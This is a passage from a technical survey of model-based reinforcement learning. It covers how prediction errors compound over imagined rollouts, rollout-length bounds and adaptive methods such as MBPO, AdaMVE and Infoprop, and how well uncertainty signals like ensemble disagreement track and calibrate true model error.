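Suppose the model's prediction from any real state misses by at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that the model stretches differences by at most a factor $L$, so that two states a distance $d$ apart lead, under the same action, to predictions at most $Ld$ apart. Mathematicians call $L$ a Lipschitz constant. Let $e_h$ be the distance between the imagined and the real state after $h$ steps with the same actions. The next step stretches this gap to at most $Le_h$ and adds a new miss of at most $\varepsilon$:

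$$e_{h+1}\leq L\,e_h+\varepsilon$$

Both sequences start from the same real state, so $e_0=0$ and

$$e_h\leq\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{h-1})$$

The table evaluates this bound for $\varepsilon=0.01$.

| Steps | $L=0.8$ | $L=1$ | $L=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.050 | 0.30 | 11.8 |

A gate based on one-step errors would treat these three models alike. With $L=0.8$, the accumulated error never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-L)=0.05$, however long the rollout. With $L=1.2$, the accumulated error after thirty steps can be more than a thousand times the one-step error.

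The stretch factor $L$ varies across the robot's task. In empty air, a gap of one millimetre stays about one millimetre, so $L$ is close to 1. At the rim of the glass, the same gap can be the difference between grasping the glass and knocking it over, so $L$ is much larger.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove the bound for random environments too. They measure error by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. They also show that $L$ can be the smaller of the model's stretch factor and the environment's. The proof with the model's factor uses errors at real states, which an agent can measure, whereas the proof with the environment's factor uses errors at imagined states, which it can't.

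The bound is exact for some linear models but usually pessimistic, because it assumes that every error pushes in the same direction. With $L=1$, thirty independent errors of 0.01 in random directions typically add up to about 0.055, while the bound gives 0.30. Using the bound also requires knowing $\varepsilon$, the largest one-step error, when an agent has only an average. The average can be 0.01 even if the error at the rim is 0.5.

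Limiting $L$ during training is one remedy, and Asadi and colleagues report that it helped their neural-network models. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise attributes the growth of errors mainly to training an unconstrained model on prediction loss. But a model that can't amplify differences between states also can't reproduce a glass tipping over, so a strict limit on $L$ can raise $\varepsilon$.

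### From model error to lost reward

In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) ask how much return a policy can lose when it trains on $k$-step rollouts. Their agent, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), picks recorded states at random, runs its current policy in the model for $k$ steps from each, and trains SAC on the imagined transitions.

Two quantities determine the possible loss. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the largest difference between the current policy and the one that collected the data, and let $\epsilon_{m'}$ bound the model's expected one-step error on the states that the current policy visits. Both are total variation distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. After combining two terms, the bound says that the real return falls short of the return estimated from the rollouts by at most

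$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\,\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{k\,\epsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

Longer rollouts shrink the left term, because they show more of what the current policy does, and increase the right term, because each step adds model error. Going from $k$ to $k+1$ steps lowers the total only if

$$\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi>\epsilon_{m'}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon_\pi=0.1$, the best length is seven steps for a model error of 0.05, three for 0.08, and zero for any error above 0.1.

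An agent can usually measure its model's error only on data from the old policy. If $\epsilon_m$ is that error, a cautious version of the bound replaces $\epsilon_{m'}$ with $\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi$. The condition then can't hold for any $k$, so under this bound, the best choice is not to use the model at all.

Janner and colleagues therefore measured how well models generalise. They trained a model on one policy's data, kept improving the policy without retraining the model, and recorded the model's error. The error rose as the policy moved away from the data, but more slowly for models trained on more data. The measured slope of this rise replaces the factor 2 in the bound. If the slope is well below 1 and $\epsilon_m$ is small, short rollouts are worthwhile.

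The formula is more useful for understanding the trade-off than for choosing the length. In the seven-step example, with a largest reward of 1, it allows a shortfall of 16.6, although no policy can earn a return above 10. Minimising the error can also produce a poor policy. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that branches of length zero give the smallest reward error but produce a policy that does not account for future rewards.

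### Why start from real states?

Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on tasks of 1,000 steps. If every rollout started at the beginning of the task, the model would have to stay accurate for 600 steps for the agent to practise what happens at step 600. With branching, the agent can start from a state recorded at step 600 and needs only one accurate prediction. The length of a rollout therefore doesn't have to match the length of the task, and many short rollouts can replace a few long ones.

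On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. MBPO makes 20 to 40 policy updates per real step, but this doesn't explain most of the gain, because SAC learned only marginally faster when it made about as many updates without a model.

In tests on Hopper, the best schedule increased the rollout length $k$ from 1 to 15 during training, but keeping it at 1 preserved much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, yet the policy learned less well from them than from shorter ones. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

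*Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) uses only single-step rollouts and chooses their starting states to make the imagined data as varied as possible. An agent can use held-out data to estimate the error of such rollouts without knowing $L$. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), once the model is trusted enough, practical versions of MBPO often train on about 5 to 20 imagined transitions for every real one.

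### Learning the accumulated error

MBPO uses the same rollout length everywhere, but we can trust a longer rollout when the hand is far from the glass than when it is beside it. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduces AdaMVE, a form of value expansion that adapts the rollout length to each state by learning how much model error accumulates after that state.

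The method treats one-step error like a reward. Let $W(s,a)$ be the distance between the predicted and the real next state, and let $\hat{\mathcal E}(s,a,h)$ be the discounted sum of such errors over the next $h$ steps. Then

$$\hat{\mathcal E}(s,a,h)=W(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{\mathcal E}(s',a',h-1)\right],\qquad\hat{\mathcal E}(s,a,0)=0$$

where $s'$ is the real next state and $a'$ the next action. The recursion has the same form as the one for values, so the agent can use temporal-difference learning. It moves each estimate towards the error just observed plus the discounted estimate for the next state, much as Q-learning does with rewards. The replay buffer supplies all the data.

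Suppose the one-step errors on the way to the glass are 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5, and $\gamma=0.9$. From the first state, the accumulated error is 0.01 after one step, 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.19 after two, and about 0.60 after three, while the average one-step error in that state's region would be only 0.01.

Xiao and colleagues prove that the error of an $h$-step target is at most $\gamma K$ times the accumulated error, where $K$ measures how steeply the value estimates change with the state. The agent doesn't know $K$, so it can't tell which accumulated error is too large. Instead of applying a threshold, AdaMVE averages the targets for all horizons with weights proportional to $\exp(-\hat{\mathcal E}/\tau)$. For the approach to the glass and $\tau=0.1$, the weights are:

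| Imagined steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated error | 0 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Weight | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.1% |

With a perfect model, all horizons get equal weight, so the average horizon is only half the maximum.

Xiao and colleagues gave the agent in a four-room maze a model that was perfect in three rooms and predicted random positions in the fourth. AdaMVE learned to use almost no imagined steps in the fourth room. It learned much faster than a standard agent without a model, while value expansion with a fixed horizon of five steps diverged. AdaMVE also did better than both alternatives when a model trained in an open space was used in a space with walls.

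In both tests the model stayed fixed. When the agent trained its model as it went along, plain AdaMVE brought no improvement, because the model changed faster than the error estimates could adjust. The moving average has the same problem because it includes old errors. When Xiao and colleagues trained the model only on the half of each batch with the smallest estimated errors, AdaMVE did better than all the other methods they tested, including one that used an ensemble. But a model trained this way may never learn difficult transitions, such as how a glass tips.

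### A separate length for each opponent

Other agents can also be hard to predict. In *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) give each agent a model of the environment and a model of each other agent, which they call an opponent even in cooperative tasks. Their bound on lost return has a separate error term for each opponent, and every term grows with the rollout length.

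In a rollout of $k$ steps, the agent uses its model of opponent $j$ for the first

$$n_j=\left\lfloor k\,\frac{\min_i\epsilon_i}{\epsilon_j}\right\rfloor$$

steps, where $\epsilon_j$ is that model's error and the brackets mean rounding down. For the remaining steps, it sends the imagined state to the real opponent and asks what it would do. With $k=10$ and errors of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25, the three opponent models run for 10, 5 and 2 steps. The number of steps times the error is 0.5 for each.

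In a cooperative navigation task, this scheme accumulated less error than using the opponent models at every step. It also reached the same performance as querying the real opponents every time, with fewer exchanges between agents. It works only where opponents can be queried about hypothetical states. Because the formula compares the opponent models only with each other, the most accurate one is used for all $k$ steps, even if its predictions are poor.

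### Infoprop

In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) try to make long rollouts reliable instead of avoiding them. MBPO draws each next state from a randomly chosen ensemble member, so differences between members add randomness. This randomness accumulates over the rollout and makes imagined states more spread out than real ones. Their method, Infoprop, removes the added randomness and tracks how much model error may have corrupted the rollout.

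For one state variable, the agent first fuses the members' predictions into a single bell curve:

$$\frac{1}{\bar\sigma^2}=\frac1E\sum_e\frac{1}{\sigma_e^2},\qquad\bar\mu=\frac{\bar\sigma^2}{E}\sum_e\frac{\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2}$$

The variance $\bar\sigma^2$ estimates the noise in the environment. The spread of the members' means around $\bar\mu$ estimates the model error:

$$\sigma_\Delta^2=\frac1E\sum_e(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^2$$

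The agent then draws a state $\hat s$ from a random member, as MBPO does, and treats it as a noisy measurement of the real next state. The corrected estimate is a bell curve with

$$\text{mean}=\bar\mu+G(\hat s-\bar\mu),\qquad\text{variance}=(1-G)\,\bar\sigma^2,\qquad G=\frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2+\sigma_\Delta^2}$$

The rollout continues from a state drawn from this curve. Over many draws, the imagined states scatter only as much as the estimated noise.

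In the earlier example, three members predict where an unfamiliar push will leave the glass, with means of 4, 5 and 9 cm and variances of 1, 1 and 4. The fused mean is 5.0, the noise variance is 1.33 and the model-error variance is 5.67, so $G$ is 0.19. If the randomly chosen member predicts 9 cm, the corrected mean is only 5.8 cm, and the remaining variance is 1.08. For a familiar push with means of 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1, the remaining variance is about 0.007 whether the members predict a noise variance of 1 or of 9, so it reflects their disagreement and hardly depends on the predicted noise.

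Infoprop converts it into entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify the real state once the agent has seen the model's proposal. If the agent records positions to a tenth of a millimetre, the entropy is about 5.1 bits for the familiar push and 8.7 for the unfamiliar one. The sum over a rollout measures how much information about the real path has been lost.

A rollout ends when a single step loses too much information or when the total loss grows too large. The limit on a single step keeps the rollout in a region like the certain set described earlier. The agent sets both limits separately for each state variable, using the losses on its recorded transitions. The limit on a single step is the 99th percentile of those losses, and the limit on the total is 100 times the 1st percentile. If the 1st percentile is 3 bits, the limit on the total is 300 bits, and a rollout that loses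 5.1 bits per step ends after 58 steps.

On Hopper, Infoprop rollouts of up to 100 steps stayed closer to the real data than MBPO's rollouts of 11 steps. Across the standard robot tasks, the Infoprop agent generally learned as well as MACURA or better, and much better than MBPO. But on Humanoid, learning was unstable. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the value estimates overfitted and that the networks lost some of their ability to learn.

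The method assumes that the model has negligible bias wherever the agent uses it. Like other ensemble methods, it can't detect an error that all members share, so a rollout can lose few bits of information and still be very inaccurate.

### Racing the Mini Wheelbot

*Learning to Race in Minutes* (Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe, 2026) tested Infoprop on the Mini Wheelbot, a unicycle robot. The robot balances with a reaction wheel and turns partly by gyroscopic effects, so it has to plan its turns well ahead. The researchers used no physics simulator. They sent each batch of driving data to a computing cluster, which retrained the ensemble, improved the policy in imagined rollouts, and returned it to the robot.

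The robot completed its first lap after six minutes of real driving and reached its best performance after 11. For about one of those 11 minutes, a person steered it by joystick while a predictive controller balanced it.

| | Average speed | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive controller | 0.15 m/s | 0.33 m/s |
| Learned policy | 0.5 m/s | 0.97 m/s |

The policy learned to let the wheel slip in fast corners, which is hard to capture in a hand-written simulator. The comparison with the baseline somewhat favors the policy, because nobody had designed a controller for racing this robot. The baseline is a neural network that imitates a slower predictive controller, and *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025) presents it as a way to drive the robot by keyboard. Subhasish and colleagues describe a single training run and don't compare Infoprop with short rollouts on the robot. Their result shows that a learned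 model can support fast learning on difficult hardware, but not how much the long rollouts contributed.

### When the better one-step model is worse

A model can also be trained to handle its own errors. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, train a model of a walking robot to predict eight steps in a row, with its own outputs fed back as inputs, and reduce the error over all eight. The usual alternative, teacher forcing, supplies the true state before every prediction, so it minimises the one-step error directly but never trains the model on slightly wrong states.

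Singh (2026) reports an independent reproduction in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*. Singh trained the model with teacher forcing and with rollout training on simulated recordings of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, holding out each of the ten recordings once. After 368 steps, or 7.4 seconds, the error with teacher forcing was 5.9 times the error with rollout training, and rollout training did better on all ten recordings.

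The ranking reversed for one-step predictions. Teacher forcing had a slightly smaller error on 300 short windows, though its error was smaller on only six of the ten recordings.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, a follow-up by Singh (2026), traces the reversal over several horizons. It uses a different error measure, so its last figure is not exactly 5.9.

| Steps ahead | 1 | 24 | 100 | 368 |
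|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with teacher forcing ÷ error with rollout training | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

The stretch factor helps explain the table. Singh started two copies of a model from almost identical internal states, gave them the same commands, and measured how fast they drifted apart. The gap grew at a rate of 0.61 per second for models trained to predict one step ahead and shrank at 0.43 per second for models trained on eight-step rollouts. At 50 steps per second, these rates correspond to average stretch factors of about 1.012 and 0.991. Because these factors compound, over 368 steps a small gap grows about 90-fold in the first case and shrinks to 4% of its size in the second.

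A small stretch factor doesn't make a model accurate. A model that always predicted the same posture would have a stretch factor of $L=0$ but a large one-step error $\varepsilon$. In Singh's main comparison, 17 models did worse after 100 steps than assuming no change, and 15 of them did not amplify small differences. The original model released by Li and colleagues does amplify them, yet its errors are low, perhaps because it had about 750 times as much training data.

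Choosing a model by its one-step error can favor one that predicts long sequences poorly. Among 57 models that Singh trained in different ways, those with smaller one-step errors tended to have larger errors after 100 steps, with a rank correlation of −0.50. Across a larger group that also included compressed copies, the error after eight steps predicted the 100-step error much better than the one-step error did (0.84 against 0.32). An agent can compute an eight-step error from its own records by starting the model at a recorded state, replaying the next eight recorded actions, and comparing the model's prediction with what happened. Because the actions come from old policies, this check can miss errors that appear only under the current policy.

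These results cover one robot with one gait on flat ground, and even the better training method left large errors. After two seconds, in which the robot travelled 1.5 metres, the rollout-trained model's predicted position was off by 0.51 metres. Assuming that the robot kept its last measured velocity gave a smaller error of 0.45 metres.

Accurate prediction over several steps did not guarantee a useful policy either. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the released model on data from a physics simulator, trained policies inside the copies, and tested those policies in the simulator. All 18 copies predicted the simulator's physics better than the original model, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk. This may be because a policy in training tries movements that the test recordings don't contain.

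## Which signal follows the true error most closely?

The signals described so far have different units and scales, so comparing them means checking how each one changes with the model's actual error. Several tests can check this, and a signal can pass one but fail another.

### Order, proportion and size

Suppose a model misplaces the glass by 1, 2, 3 and 10 cm in four predictions, and an ensemble gives these predictions standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 cm.

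Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the two lists and runs from −1 to 1. Here it is 1, because the order is the same. Pearson's correlation measures how close the pairs lie to a straight line. It is 0.89 here, because the last error is out of proportion to the others. Calibration concerns whether the predicted errors are the right size. A common measure is one-sigma coverage, the share of errors no larger than one predicted standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, one-sigma coverage should be about 68% and two-sigma coverage about 95%. In this example both are zero.

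If a gate keeps a set share of predictions, those with the lowest scores, the signal only has to rank predictions correctly by error. If the gate uses a threshold, the signal has to rank predictions correctly near the threshold, and the threshold has to be set at the right value. Eisele and colleagues tested their threshold on CartPole by measuring errors inside the set of states and actions where they classed the model as certain. For each of the first five models in a training run, every state and action they evaluated in that set had a one-step error below 0.01. A high correlation between signal and error doesn't guarantee such a result. In the bound that Frauenknecht and colleagues use, the possible loss of return depends on the largest model error anywhere in the region where the agent trusts the model, so one badly wrong prediction with a low score can matter more than many correctly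 ranked ones.

A random gate also needs a signal that is proportional to the true error. If the gate divides each signal by the largest and subtracts the result from 1, it accepts the four predictions above with probabilities of 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%. With the true errors, the probabilities would be 90%, 80%, 70% and 0%. The gate therefore rejects most predictions with a 3 cm error, even though the signal ranks the errors perfectly.

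A reward penalty subtracts a multiple of the signal from each imagined reward, and a single multiplier suits every prediction only if the signal is a constant fraction of the error. In the example, the error is 10 times the signal for the first three predictions and 25 times the signal for the last, so a multiplier of 10 suits the small errors but penalizes the large one too little.

### Errors caused by a small network

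Abbas and colleagues tested whether signals of parameter uncertainty can also detect model inadequacy. They trained networks on 5,000 noise-free points from the curve

$$y = x + \sin(4x) + \sin(13x)$$

with $x$ between −1 and 2. The largest network had three hidden layers of 64 units, the middle one had a single layer of 2,048, and the smallest had a single layer of 64. They compared learned variance with dropout, an ordinary ensemble, and ensembles with randomised priors, with and without resampled data.

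They expected learned variance to work because a complicated function can be described as a simple function with complicated disturbances. For example, $x+\sin(x)$ is a straight line plus a disturbance that depends on $x$. A network that can fit only the line treats $\sin(x)$ as noise, so its learned variance rises where the function is far from the line.

The largest network fitted the curve, and the ensemble's spread was small on the training interval and large outside it, as it should be. The other parameter-uncertainty methods behaved similarly. The two smaller networks missed parts of the curve inside the interval. There, learned variance reliably reflected the errors, while dropout, the ensemble and the randomised priors did not. Abbas and colleagues found the same pattern with other learning rates, although they judged it from plots without calculating correlations. The middle network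 has more units than the largest, so its errors may be partly due to what 300 passes through the data could achieve, and not only to limits on what the network could represent.

They then used the signals for planning on Acrobot, where value expansion with small models had severely damaged learning. Their selective version weights the targets with the same exponential formula as AdaMVE, but uses the sum of predicted variances along the rollout instead of a learned estimate of accumulated error.

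Learned variance prevented the damage over 30 runs. Even with models of 4 and 16 hidden units, the agent learned faster than the same agent without a model and did as well in the end. It also learned faster with 64 and 128 units, perhaps because a large model is unreliable early in training too. The weights on longer rollouts were higher for larger models, as they should be. The new loss function does not explain the improvement, because ordinary value expansion still failed with a model trained on the same loss.

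Ensemble variance worked about as well as learned variance early in training, but the performance of the agent using ensemble variance consistently collapsed later. Abbas and colleagues suspect that the networks in the ensemble had converged on similar wrong parameters. If so, the signal failed when the agent had collected the most data, and a short trial would have missed the problem.

One experiment compared the signals directly by training 20 networks with 4 hidden units each and measuring how strongly each signal correlated with the true squared error on transitions from the replay buffer. During training, the correlation fell for ensemble variance and rose for learned variance. The total mixture variance, which combines the two, correlated with the error more strongly than either throughout training.

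This is good evidence for combining the signals when the model is small. But Acrobot is deterministic, so none of the learned variance came from randomness in the task. In a noisy task, learned variance would also be high where outcomes are random, even if the model is as good as possible there. The replay buffer contains only actions the agent has taken, so the correlations don't measure how well the signals work for untried actions.

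### Errors that a policy exploits

Lu and colleagues designed a harder test for offline learning, where a policy can drift away from a fixed dataset with no new data to correct it. To test whether the signals detect the errors that arise when a policy exploits the model, they trained policies inside learned models without any penalty for uncertainty and selected the five whose returns the models overestimated most. They generated rollouts with these policies, then loaded each imagined state and action into the simulator to find the true next state.

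The table shows each signal's correlation with the squared error, averaged over datasets from policies of different quality. Ensemble standard deviation is the square root of the total mixture variance. The variance of log-likelihoods measures how much the ensemble members differ in the probability they give to a sampled next state.

| Signal | HalfCheetah, Spearman | HalfCheetah, Pearson | Hopper, Spearman | Hopper, Pearson |
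|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Largest predicted variance | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| One-versus-rest score | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Ensemble standard deviation ranked the errors best, but only slightly better than the next two signals. The largest predicted variance did nearly as well, although it is meant to measure noise. These simulated robots are deterministic, so the learned variances could reflect only errors in the model, as on Acrobot.

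The one-versus-rest score barely ranked the errors on HalfCheetah, although Pan and colleagues had found it better than two alternatives in their gate. Lu and colleagues note that its designers meant it for agents that collect data as they learn and have far less of it. They also suspect that scores based on the details of each predicted distribution are sensitive to small faults in those distributions. The score also varies with which ensemble member is randomly chosen.

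An easier test used recorded data from other policies instead of rollouts that exploit the model. On HalfCheetah, the rank correlation between ensemble standard deviation and true error was 0.82 in that test, compared with 0.61 under exploitation. On Hopper, it was 0.79 in both. A signal can therefore look better on held-out recordings than it will be once a policy starts to exploit the model.

Lu and colleagues also tested how well the signals detect the largest errors. A prediction from the worst 1% had a 93% chance of having a higher ensemble standard deviation than one from the other 99%. Because large errors are rare, a threshold on this signal can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of the worst 1% and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 predictions, it flags 9 of the 10 worst and 99 others, so 92% of its alarms are false. This is acceptable for a gate,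 because each false alarm discards only one imagined transition. But an agent that stops to collect real data after every alarm would waste most of those trials.

When a signal is used as a reward penalty, its size matters as well as how it ranks predictions. The ensemble's variance and standard deviation rank predictions almost identically, but the variance makes large values stand out more because it is squared. In the search for good settings, agents with the variance penalty never did well on Hopper, but on HalfCheetah they did much better than agents with the standard deviation penalty.

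Lu and colleagues also tested ensemble standard deviation with 20-step rollouts and an automatically adjusted penalty weight, using the same settings for every task. The average score was 43% higher than that of MOPO, an earlier offline agent that penalises the largest predicted variance. MOPO used rollouts of at most five steps and a fixed weight, so the gain can't be credited to the signal alone.

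### Does distance from the data help?

Adding a measure of how far an input lies from the training data may not improve a weak signal, because distance is not the same as error. Lu and colleagues found that ensemble standard deviation was better at picking out the 10% of inputs with the largest errors (0.90, where 0.5 is chance) than the 10% farthest from the data (0.79). Some predictions far from the data were accurate, and refusing them would have thrown away useful practice.

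*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested such a combination on models that predict encoded images of a running robot. Five networks shared a fixed image encoder. Their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the error in situations produced by a trained policy, which were close to the training data. In situations produced by random actions, the correlation was 0.027, no better than chance. Less familiar starting states and less familiar actions each made the ranking worse.

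Vakalis then combined disagreement and distance from the training data into one score, weighting them equally. For these five networks, the combined score ranked errors slightly better overall than disagreement alone. Vakalis also applied the same formula to two other kinds of learned model, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel.

| Model | Disagreement | Distance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.521 | 0.756 |
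| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.388 |

The combination was slightly worse for both. This test covers one fixed formula on one task, so it doesn't rule out other ways of using distance. In DEUP, for example, a network learns from recorded errors how much weight to give density and variance. But a correction that works for one model needs to be tested again before it is used on another.

The poor ranking under random actions is a more serious problem, because an agent most needs a warning in unfamiliar situations, where it has no past errors to consult. The five networks share an encoder, which may be part of the cause. Berger and colleagues found a related problem in networks built on one shared model.

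### The right order but the wrong size

Singh measured ranking and calibration separately on RWM-U, a later version of the Robotic World Model for the ANYmal D robot. RWM-U has an ensemble of five predictors and subtracts their disagreement from imagined rewards. Singh compared this disagreement with the model's actual errors on 20 separate stretches of recorded walking.

Over rollouts of 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and true error was 0.90. Some of that correlation could come from rollout length, since errors usually grow with each step and a step counter alone would rank them fairly well. Singh found that disagreement ranked the errors better than a step counter at every horizon of eight steps or more.

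Calibration was poor. At 100 steps, one-sigma coverage was 4.6% instead of 68%. Reaching 68% would have required predicted standard deviations 31 times as large. The required factor was already 6.6 at a single step, so accumulated error can't be the only cause of the poor calibration.

One cause is that each of the five predictors shares 89% of its parameters with the others. They are small networks on top of the same large one, so all five tend to make the same mistakes. Singh trained other ensembles to measure the effect of this sharing. The table gives the mean squared error at one step divided by the squared error that the spread implies. This ratio would be 1 for a calibrated ensemble.

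| Ensemble | Error ÷ implied error, one step |
|---|---|
| Released model | 174 |
| Singh's version, shared network | 7.6 |
| Five separate networks | 2.6 |

The spread among separate networks came closest to the true error but was still too small. Some of the remaining error may be model inadequacy, which the spread among similar networks cannot measure. The last two rows are based on only four stretches of walking. The separate networks also have 3.5 times as many parameters in total, so their independence may not explain all of the improvement.

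Another cause is the way the released code runs rollouts. After each step, it averages the five predictions and gives all five predictors this average as their next input. Suppose one predictor expects the robot to drift 1 mm to the left per step and another expects 1 mm to the right. They would be 200 mm apart after 100 steps if each continued from its own predictions, but restarting from the average keeps them within 2 mm of each other, however uncertain the robot's position has become. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own output, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

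RWM-U also learns a variance, which the code computes but doesn't use in the penalty. It could not have helped, because it was 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error. Instead of the likelihood loss that Abbas and colleagues used, the code draws a random sample $\mu+\sigma z$ from the predicted bell curve, where $z$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and penalises its squared distance from the outcome $y$. On average this equals

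$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\mu+\sigma z-y)^2\right]=(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$$

which is smallest at $\sigma=0$ whatever the error. In a test with artificial noise, this loss gave a standard deviation 22 times too small, while a likelihood loss gave almost exactly the right one. Two agents can therefore both have a "learned variance" while only one of them has a useful signal.

### Recalibration

A designer can correct the size of a signal by comparing it with recorded errors. For each prediction at a given horizon, the designer divides the error by the predicted standard deviation. The designer then finds the value that 68% of these ratios do not exceed and multiplies future predicted standard deviations by it. If the value is 31, a predicted standard deviation of 0.01 becomes 0.31.

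RWM-U needs a different multiplier at each horizon, because the right value rises from 6.6 at one step to 42 at 368 steps. Singh therefore fitted the multipliers on nine recorded episodes and tested them on the tenth. One-sigma coverage came within ten percentage points of 68% at every horizon. Two-sigma coverage at 100 steps was only 84%, below the expected 95%, because very large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. A threshold meant to exclude these rare errors would still miss too many of them.

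The released model may have been trained on these ten episodes. In tests of Singh's own models on episodes left out of their training, coverage at 100 steps was 67% overall, but the multipliers were accurate in only 72 of 180 checks. Coverage was too high in some cases and too low in others, and these errors offset each other in the overall figure.

Recalibration multiplies every signal at one horizon by the same number. This does not change their order, so it can't help a gate that ranks predictions made at the same step, but it can help a reward penalty or a fixed threshold. Recalibration also assumes that future episodes resemble the recorded ones, which soon stops being true if the policy is still learning.

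The agent could use its average recent prediction error to rescale the ensemble's disagreement. If recent errors average 0.6 and the ensemble's disagreement on the same predictions averages 0.1, the agent could multiply new disagreements by six. The rescaled values would keep the ensemble's ranking of predictions, but their overall size would come from observed errors. The correction would adapt as the model improves, but like any moving average it would lag behind sudden changes, and the right factor might be different for actions the agent has not tried.

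These uncertainty tests again cover only one robot and one gait, with no policy training, so they don't measure how much the poor calibration would harm an agent. The RWM-U paper does not claim that its uncertainty estimates are calibrated, and the method's penalty weight can make up for a constant error in their scale.

Ensembles can also overstate their errors. Benechehab and colleagues found this on Hopper when they used the total mixture variance, which adds the members' disagreement to their learned variances. If each learned variance already matches the error, adding the disagreement makes the total too large. Singh measured disagreement alone, so the two results are compatible.

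Benechehab and colleagues also compared calibration with the final policy's score, on a scale where a fully trained agent scores 100. Their measure of miscalibration is the largest gap between the predicted and actual distributions of outcomes, so 0 means perfect calibration. The single models used their own learned variance as a penalty.

| Model | Miscalibration, medium data | Score, medium data | Miscalibration, random data | Score, random data |
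|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, predicts variables in sequence | 0.056 | 67.0 | 0.134 | 31.3 |
| Single ordinary network | 0.117 | 33.1 | 0.146 | 17.5 |
| Ensemble | 0.233 | 14.1 | 0.217 | 32.0 |

The evidence that better calibration improves policies is suggestive at best. On data from a moderately good policy, the three models ranked in the same order by calibration and by score, but this would happen by chance one time in six. On data from a random policy, the ensemble had the worst calibration and the highest score. Each score also comes from only three training runs.

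### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare a gate based on a running average of prediction errors with one based on an ensemble or a Bayesian model in the same agent. The closest comparison is Xiao and colleagues' test of AdaMVE in two mazes and on two simulated robots, with five runs each. AdaMVE with selective model training did better than STEVE, a form of value expansion that gives less weight to targets on which an ensemble disagrees. STEVE's three models were not trained selectively, so the experiment compares two complete agents and can't show which signal is better.

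A fairer test would be simple to run on an agent that already has an ensemble. Before training on each new transition, the agent could record the regional average error, the learned variance and the ensemble's disagreement, and then the actual error, so that all three signals are compared on the same predictions. To include actions the agent has not taken, researchers could replay imagined transitions in a simulator, as Lu and colleagues did. They could then train the agent separately with each signal, setting each gate to admit the same share of transitions so that rollout length could not explain any difference in results.

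The existing evidence suggests that the best signal would depend on the model. Disagreement should follow the true error most closely when the networks are large and separately trained, because it can score each action separately. Recorded errors or learned variance should work better for small networks. The grasping robot's regional models may count as small, since their 20 hidden units are close to the 16 that were too few on Acrobot, although each model has to describe only a small part of the task.

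### The signals side by side

| Signal | Noise | Model inadequacy | Untested inputs | Calibration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error | Counts it as error | Detects it where the agent has been | Can only reuse the error from nearby experience | Right average size for recent predictions, but lags behind changes | Almost none |
| Learned variance | Counts it as error | Detects it within the training data | Can take arbitrary values | Depends on the loss, and often too small if fitted to training errors | One extra output |
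| Error predictor | Counts it unless the agent subtracts a separate estimate | Detects it if trained on held-out errors | Extrapolates, and works better with density as an input | New outcomes can correct it | From one small network to about five full ones |
| Ensemble disagreement | Largely ignores it | Misses errors that all members share | Often detects them, but less reliably with a shared encoder | Often too small, and may need a different correction at each horizon | About five to seven times one network |
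| Bayesian posterior variance | Separates it if the assumed noise is right | Misses it | A Gaussian process detects them, but a last-layer model can miss them | Good only if the model's assumptions hold | Small for a last layer, high for a Gaussian process with much data |

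## What should the agent do with a doubtful prediction?

An agent with a good error signal still needs a rule for responding to it. The gates described so far use a random draw or a threshold to leave doubtful transitions out of the training data. Other agents keep the doubtful prediction but give it less weight or penalize it. An agent can also check its plan more often, or avoid real actions whose outcomes its model can't predict.

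### Five responses to one rollout

Suppose the robot's hand is above the glass, and the model predicts the outcomes of three actions. An ensemble of four models gives each prediction an uncertainty score $u$, in centimetres.

| Imagined action | Predicted reward | Uncertainty $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the hand | 0 | 0.1 |
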